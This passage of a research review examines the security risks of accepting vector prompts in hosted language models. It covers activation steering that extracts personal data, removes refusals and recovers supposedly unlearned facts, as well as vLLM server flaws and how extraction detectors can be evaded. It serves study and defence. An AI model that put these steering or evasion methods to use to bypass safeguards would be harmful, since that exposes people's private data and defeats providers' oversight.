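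The researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 125 million to 8 billion parameters, on two collections of emails. They then tried to extract data from the models by adding the vectors to two existing extraction methods that use only prompts. One method improved in 15 of 18 settings and the other in 12. In the best case, the number of different names extracted from Llama 3 8B rose from 38,411 to 51,810. In another setting, the number from the smaller Phi-2 fell from 4,400 to 4,161. Subtracting the vectors usually reduced leakage, so a provider could do this as a defence.

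Marchyok and colleagues also tried steering single layers. This worked best at layer 0, the input embeddings, where adding a vector to the first token amounts to replacing that token's embedding. A vector prompt can do the same without access to the inner layers. In that test, steering raised the number of email addresses extracted from Phi-2 only slightly, from 835 to about 846. In a related experiment, the researchers wrote the vector into one row of GPT-Neo's embedding matrix, which increased extraction in 7 of 12 settings, by at most 199 records. The largest gains came from changing every layer at once, which no vector prompt can do directly.

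Refusals are another barrier to personal data. In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about the sexual orientation of public figures. They then steered selected attention heads and repeated the questions the models had not answered. This time, the models gave an answer for 80 to 96 per cent of the people in those questions.

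That figure counts a person if any of 66 combinations of settings produced an answer. GPT-4o-mini judged at least one answer factual for 69 to 90 per cent of these people, but Nakka and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. With so many attempts and few possible answers, a model could often be right by guessing. The experiment clearly shows that steering can remove this kind of refusal, but how much the models had memorised is much less clear.

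### Supposedly unlearned information

Vector prompts tuned with the weights can bring back some facts that a model was meant to have unlearned, and control vectors can too. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, used the version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to forget Harry Potter. For each question they wrote several anonymised copies with the names replaced, and computed

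v = h(Q) − (1/N) Σ h(Qₙ*)

where Q is the original question and Qₙ* is one of its N anonymised copies. The difference points towards whatever the model still associates with the names. The attacker needs access to the activations but does not need to know the answer.

They sampled 2,000 answers to each of 62 questions and scored every answer by how common its most frequent word was among the samples. The AUC, here the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, was 0.75 for the altered model, 0.92 with steering, and 0.98 for the original Llama 2. An attacker could often find the right answer by picking the most common one.

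The method failed on narrower facts. It did not increase the rate of correct answers about the invented authors in TOFU, or restore single facts that researchers had overwritten in GPT-2. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model can retrieve a fact about Harry Potter in many ways, but perhaps an obscure author's birthplace in only one.

Later work did recover TOFU facts, with a different vector and much more access. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) started with a model that knew all the TOFU authors and made one copy unlearn two of them. They made a second copy unlearn some other authors and measured how this shifted its activations. Reversing that shift in the first copy restored about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5 7B and 90 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. A vector computed from English questions also restored some answers in four other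 languages.

The vector came from questions about other authors, so it could not have supplied the missing answers itself. That avoids the objection Chen and colleagues raised against vectors tuned on the target text. But computing the vector requires the model as it was before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly. Xiang and colleagues also chose the vector strength that worked best on the forgotten facts, to estimate the worst case. Their result is good evidence that unlearning hid the facts instead of erasing them, but it doesn't show what a realistic outsider could recover.

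Some unlearning methods resist steering better than others. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) applied Seyitoğlu's attack to three models after five kinds of unlearning. Only gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, consistently brought the attack's performance close to chance. But Xiang and colleagues found that their own vector still recovered facts after gradient ascent. A provider that tested only Seyitoğlu's attack might wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

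### Whether anyone has recovered weights this way

No published work appears to recover a model's weights through a control-vector interface. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) comes closest. It reconstructs small networks, but some stages of its method use hidden activations, gradients and the true weights of earlier layers, none of which are visible to a customer who can only add vectors.

The gap in the literature does not prove that control vectors are safe, because few services accept arbitrary ones, and those that do mostly run open models, whose weights nobody needs to steal. The attacks on single transformer blocks assume that the attacker can send chosen vectors straight into a block and read its output. A control-vector interface would partly meet the first condition, because the customer could change a block's input without going through all the layers below it. It would not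 meet the second if the service returned only text. Nobody has measured how much difference the first condition makes on its own, so a provider that opened its inner layers to arbitrary vectors would be taking an untested risk. It could avoid most of that risk by offering only a strength setting or a short list of features instead.

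## Server flaws, monitoring and limits on accepted vectors

Research on weight extraction usually assumes that the target only takes in a vector and returns the correct answer. A real service also runs software that receives a file, unpacks it and passes the contents to the model. Flaws in that software can give an attacker far more than the model's answers would. vLLM, the open-source server that accepts prompt vectors, has had several such flaws since November 2025.

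### The flaws in vLLM

Security researchers give each publicly known flaw a CVE number. Four of these numbers cover vLLM's handling of prompt vectors.

| Flaw | Published | Affected versions | Possible consequences | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | November 2025 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | Crash, and potentially code execution | 0.11.1 turned the feature off by default |
| CVE-2026-56340 | June 2026 | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 | Crash or exhausted resources, and potentially memory corruption | 0.13.0 added the missing check |
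| CVE-2026-55514 | July 2026 | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | Shutdown of the whole server | 0.24.0 |
| CVE-2026-73557 | August 2026 | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 | Malformed input gets past the earlier check | 0.26.0 |

Customers send vectors to vLLM in a file format from PyTorch, the library vLLM uses for its calculations. According to *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, vLLM loaded these files without enough checks, and a change in PyTorch had turned off a safeguard that would have caught some malformed ones. A malformed file could make the server write to memory outside the space reserved for the vectors, which could crash the server or potentially let the sender run code on it.

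Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* page rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and warns that code execution could fully compromise the service. Red Hat describes the vulnerable part of the server as open to users who have not logged in, but scores the flaw as requiring at least a low level of access. Which description applies probably depends on whether the operator requires an API key.

Version 0.11.1 of vLLM stopped accepting prompt vectors unless the operator turned the feature on. OSV's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (January 2026), an advisory in a database of flaws in open-source software, explained that this fix was insufficient because it left the cause in place. Operators who turned the feature on were still exposed until version 0.13.0, which began checking the files properly. They would have included anyone offering the interface that Yang and colleagues propose.

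The leftover flaw got its own number, CVE-2026-56340, only in June. OSV gives it the same 8.8 severity score as the original flaw and rates the risk to confidential data as high. But NVD analysts judged that it threatened only the availability of the service, although their entry also mentions possible memory corruption. Red Hat listed its commercial AI Inference Server as affected.

CVE-2026-55514 has a different cause. It affects models that use M-RoPE, a way of encoding positions in text, images and video. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), anyone with permission to use the Completions interface could crash the engine on these models, and take down the entire server, by sending a request containing only vectors. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 6.5.

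The fix in version 0.13.0 had a gap. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026), when the server processed several vector inputs at the same time, their checks could interfere with each other and let a malformed input through. This flaw scored 6.3, with a low impact on availability and none on confidentiality. vLLM has since published *Release v0.28.0*, which is newer than all the fixed versions.

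A related flaw involved vectors that represent images or other media. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) reports that vectors of the wrong width could crash the engine, even on models not meant to accept such input. The problem dated back to version 0.5.5. OSV (2026) advises operators to use API keys to restrict access to trusted users.

### How a server flaw could expose the weights

A server has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it, so someone who can run code on that server may be able to read the weights and send them elsewhere, without inferring them from the model's answers. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can carry in about two minutes. Copying the same weights through the model's sampled output would take at least 7.5 billion tokens.

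In *vLLM Serving Framework Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution*, which covers another vLLM flaw, the security company PointGuard AI warns that an attacker who gained control of the host could reach the model weights, passwords and connected databases. How much an intruder could take would depend on the server program's permissions and on whether the operator had blocked outgoing connections.

There appear to be no reports of anyone stealing model weights through the prompt-vector flaws. The advisories describe code execution as possible but do not report that anyone achieved it. In January 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *Buffer overflow in vLLM* (2025) listed no public exploit for the first flaw. The official record for the August flaw, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which found no exploitation. CISA made that assessment on the day the flaw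 became public, so it does not cover any later exploitation.

Other inputs carry similar risks. Kodem's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers run code on vLLM servers hosting video models by sending a malicious video link. The flaw affected versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, could be exploited without a login and had a severity score of 9.8, higher than any of the prompt-vector flaws. A provider that already accepts video therefore has a comparable problem without accepting vectors, although each new kind of input adds code that can contain mistakes.

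Three of the four prompt-vector flaws involve "sparse" arrays, a storage format that lists only the entries that are not zero. A learned vector prompt has few zeros, so a service has little reason to accept sparse arrays. It could take a plain list of numbers instead, or unpack each file in a separate process that has no access to the model's weights. These precautions are inferred from the causes of the flaws, and they would not have prevented the M-RoPE crash, which did not involve sparse arrays.

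Closed providers may run their own server software, in which case these flaws would not affect them. But making a vector interface safe can take a long time. vLLM needed repeated fixes over nine months, and its documentation still recommends the feature only for trusted users.

### Reading a vector prompt

Yang and colleagues assume that the provider monitors queries, which they say is typical of large deployed services. But a filter that checks the words of a prompt can't check a vector. In NVIDIA's Dynamo software, for example, a request can contain both text and vectors, but the server then ignores the text. A text-only filter would therefore approve or reject the request based on words the model never receives.

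Monitoring is easier if a proxy converts customers' text into vectors before the request reaches the model, as in the set-up NVIDIA describes for NIM. The proxy could check the text before converting it. But customers who send text don't get the benefits of learned vectors.

Looking up the token nearest to each learned vector does little to explain a prompt, because the vectors lie apart from those of natural language. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), for example, the tokens nearest to vectors trained to make a model's answers concise included "London" and a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate". Bailey and colleagues argued in 2023 that such unreadable prompts could leave deployed models open to malicious manipulation.

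Newer methods have a language model describe the vectors. In the same study, four vectors trained to make Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, behave as if it had read the instruction "Be concise." closed 97 per cent of the measured gap between its normal behaviour and its behaviour with the instruction. But when asked what the vectors meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite." For vectors trained to make it reply in Spanish, the model wrote its descriptions in Spanish but did not state that this was the vectors' effect.

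Training the vectors inside sentence frames such as "Be ___" and "You should ___" made the descriptions much clearer. The model then described one set of vectors as "Be concise." and another as "Please respond in Spanish." This helps a provider only if customers train their vectors the same way, which an attacker would have no reason to do. The method was also less reliable for a literary style with no obvious name, for which the model invented characters.

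In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a translator that turns a vector prompt into a written instruction. They tuned 20-vector prompts for hundreds of tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, paired each prompt with a description of its task, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce the description from the vectors. They then tested whether the translated instructions worked as text prompts on new tasks.

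The translated prompts scored 0.22 on average for how closely the model's answers matched the wording of the right answers, compared with 0.70 for the original vectors. The translations therefore kept about 32 per cent of the vectors' performance, compared with 13 per cent for an earlier method. About 84 per cent of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt that gave no information about the task.

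Some translations were badly wrong. For SST-5, the sentiment task that Yang and colleagues used in their own experiment, the translator produced instructions for sorting messages into invitations, requests for retweets and general information. A provider relying on that description would have approved the prompt for the wrong reason.

The translator works only with vectors made for a single base model. Kongsomjit and colleagues needed about three days of computing to build a translator, including tuning the example prompts, so a provider could reasonably train one for its own model. But their examples taught the translator only to name a prompt's task, so its description might leave out a hidden effect that the prompt has while performing that task.

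Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied hidden effects in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They told the open model Qwen2.5 7B to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. The resulting dataset never mentioned the animal. They then tuned 128 vectors to make the model reproduce the dataset, and asked it to put those vectors into words. The animal appeared in the final description in 18 of 20 runs, but never in the results of seven methods that searched for a text prompt directly.

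Asking the model once was unreliable, because it sometimes gave a stock answer such as "You are a helpful assistant". The researchers' method, SALVE, therefore builds a description sentence by sentence:

1. The model writes 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts.
2. The program uses each of the 64 results as a text prompt and measures how well the model then predicts 256 examples from the dataset.
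3. It keeps the best four drafts and repeats the process, for 12 rounds by default.

Scoring one vector prompt takes 64 × 256 × 12, or 196,608, evaluations, which would be a lot of computation for a provider that had to check thousands of prompts. The scoring also requires the data used to tune the vectors, and a customer can upload a finished prompt without supplying that data. The provider could instead check whether a description makes the model behave as the vectors do, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

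A fluent description may also depend little on the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) studies models that find objects in pictures. A model using learned vectors described the objects, and a second step summarised the descriptions as a text prompt. That prompt scored 12.5 on a measure of detection accuracy. The same procedure without the vectors scored 12.2, so most of the result came from the procedure. The vectors helped more with aerial pictures, where they added 4.1 points.

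None of these studies tested vectors designed to mislead the reader or vectors that carry no instruction. The second kind may matter more for weight extraction, because the methods for isolated attention heads choose inputs that make the equations easy to solve. The provider could have an accurate description of such a vector and still have no hint of its purpose.

### Detecting extraction from patterns in traffic

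A provider can notice that someone is sending an unusual collection of prompts without understanding each one. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) built a detector on this idea in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. A small language model turns each incoming query into an embedding that represents its meaning. The detector then compares batches of queries, usually 1,500 at a time, with past queries from ordinary users.

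The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let x and x′ be different queries from the new batch, y and y′ different queries from ordinary traffic, and k a measure of similarity between two queries. Then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group and also 0.6 between the groups, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0, and the batch looks normal. If the similarity between the groups is only 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. The detector needs no examples of attacks to set its alarm threshold. It compares batches of ordinary traffic with each other and takes the value that 95 per cent of those comparisons fall below.

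Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary queries. The attack queries came from four published methods for copying a model's abilities. The table compares the detector with Mahalanobis distance, an older measure of how unusual a query is.

| Attacker's share of the batch | Batches flagged by MMD | Batches flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
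| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A service that received a million ordinary queries a day would have about 667 batches, so a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent would produce about two false alarms a day. A rate of 14.2 per cent would produce about 95, enough to make a real warning hard to notice.

The detector needs large batches to detect a small share of attack queries. In a test on five of the combinations, with 10 per cent attack traffic, it flagged 93.6 per cent of batches of 1,500 queries but only 4.8 per cent of batches of 100. The copying campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 interactions per account, less than half of a 1,500-query batch. A provider would therefore have to combine traffic from several accounts, which could dilute the attack with ordinary queries.

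Attackers can also make detection harder by choosing queries that look more like ordinary traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong tested this, detection at a 5 per cent share fell from 84 to 70 per cent for one method, but the copied model's accuracy on a sentiment task also fell, from 76.4 to 67.4 per cent. At shares of 10 per cent or more, the detector still caught every batch.

Unnoticed attack queries in the provider's record of ordinary traffic are a bigger problem. When they made up 5 per cent of the record, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7 per cent of ordinary batches. It also missed nearly all batches in which 5 per cent of queries were attacks, because those batches now looked normal.

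Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector against functional copying, not the recovery of weights, and state that it uses only the words of each query. It could still examine text that accompanies a vector prompt, but it would have nothing to embed if a request contained only vectors.

MMD can compare any two collections of vectors, so a provider could in principle apply it to the prompt vectors or to the activations they cause. This is an inference, and a text detector might fail as badly on vectors as PRADA did on text. PRADA was designed to catch attackers who query image models. When Liu, Guo and Dong applied its original form to text, it raised alarms on 51.6 per cent of ordinary users and 49.0 per cent of attackers, so its alarms were useless.

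A new vector interface would have no record of ordinary traffic to compare against, and honest use could look suspicious. An attacker using finite differences sends many nearly identical vectors. A customer tuning a prompt by black-box search may also send long series of similar vectors to see how the answers change. A detector that flagged this pattern could block the customers the interface was meant for.

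Some monitoring signals do not depend on the form of the input. Liu, Guo and Dong suggest adding timestamps, account details and information about the model's responses. A filter that checks outputs for memorised passages would also work with either text or vectors as input. It would help less against weight extraction, where each answer can look harmless.

### Limits on what customers can send

A provider could restrict the interface instead of relying on detection. Nobody appears to have tested any of the following limits as a defence for a language model that accepts vectors.

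| Limit | What it restricts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | The number of vectors in a prompt | Part of the interface that Yang and colleagues propose, but not tested as a defence |
| Bounded size | How large the numbers in each vector can be | Inferred, with some evidence that it would not be enough |
| Provider-side projection | Which vectors can reach the model | Inferred and untested |
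| No logprobs with vector inputs | The detail in each answer | Similar limits tested with text, inferred for vectors |
| Query caps | The number of experiments a customer can run | Assumed by Yang and colleagues, but not tested with vectors |
| Verified customers | Who can send vectors | Recommended by vLLM to prevent crashes, but not tested against extraction |

A fixed length would at least make requests simpler to check. Existing software already limits file size. NVIDIA's Dynamo accepts up to 10 megabytes, enough for about 600 vectors of width 4,096 at 32 bits per number. That is roughly 30 times the length of a 20-vector prompt, and a provider could set a much lower limit without affecting most customers. But a short maximum length would not block the method used in the proof for a single attention head, which needs only one or two vectors at a time.

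Limiting the size of the numbers would stop customers from sending the model extreme values, but Zheng and colleagues extracted complete transformer blocks under such a limit. A stricter rule could require every vector to lie close to a real token's embedding. In the strictest version, the server would replace each vector with its nearest token, which would turn the prompt back into text and probably destroy what the customer had trained into the vectors. A useful limit would have to fall between these extremes, and no published experiment shows where.

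A private projection on the server would conceal the hidden width and prevent customers from knowing exactly which vectors entered the first layer, which the proof for a single attention head requires them to know. Customers could still control the input by changing their own numbers in small steps. The projection would also be a fairly simple secret, since converting vectors of 512 numbers to a width of 4,096 takes a matrix of about 2.1 million numbers, far fewer than the weights of a typical language model. Whether an attacker could work around it is an open question.

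If a provider withheld logprobs from requests that contain vectors, an attacker would learn less from each answer. Similar restrictions on text requests made the attack by Carlini and colleagues more expensive. But customers who tune a prompt by black-box search would have a cruder score for comparing candidates, so the interface would be less useful to anyone who doesn't already have a prompt tuned elsewhere.

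Query caps involve the same conflict. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists slower query rates and anomaly detection among the defences against attackers who adapt their queries. Neuronpedia limits steering of open models to 240 requests an hour. At that rate, the 16.8 million queries needed for one isolated attention head with a width of 4,096 would take about eight years. But an honest customer would need two weeks to estimate a single gradient for a 20-vector prompt by changing one coordinate at a time. Better search methods use far fewer queries, so a provider would need to measure what its customers require before choosing a cap.

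Someone with many accounts can also easily get round a cap on each account, which is why Diao and colleagues treat copying through multiple accounts as a central threat. Verifying customers' identities would make it harder to open thousands of accounts and would let the provider apply one cap to a whole organisation. It would not stop a verified customer from misusing the interface, or a thief from using that customer's API key. Server security has the same weakness, since any authorised user could have used the M-RoPE flaw to shut the server down.
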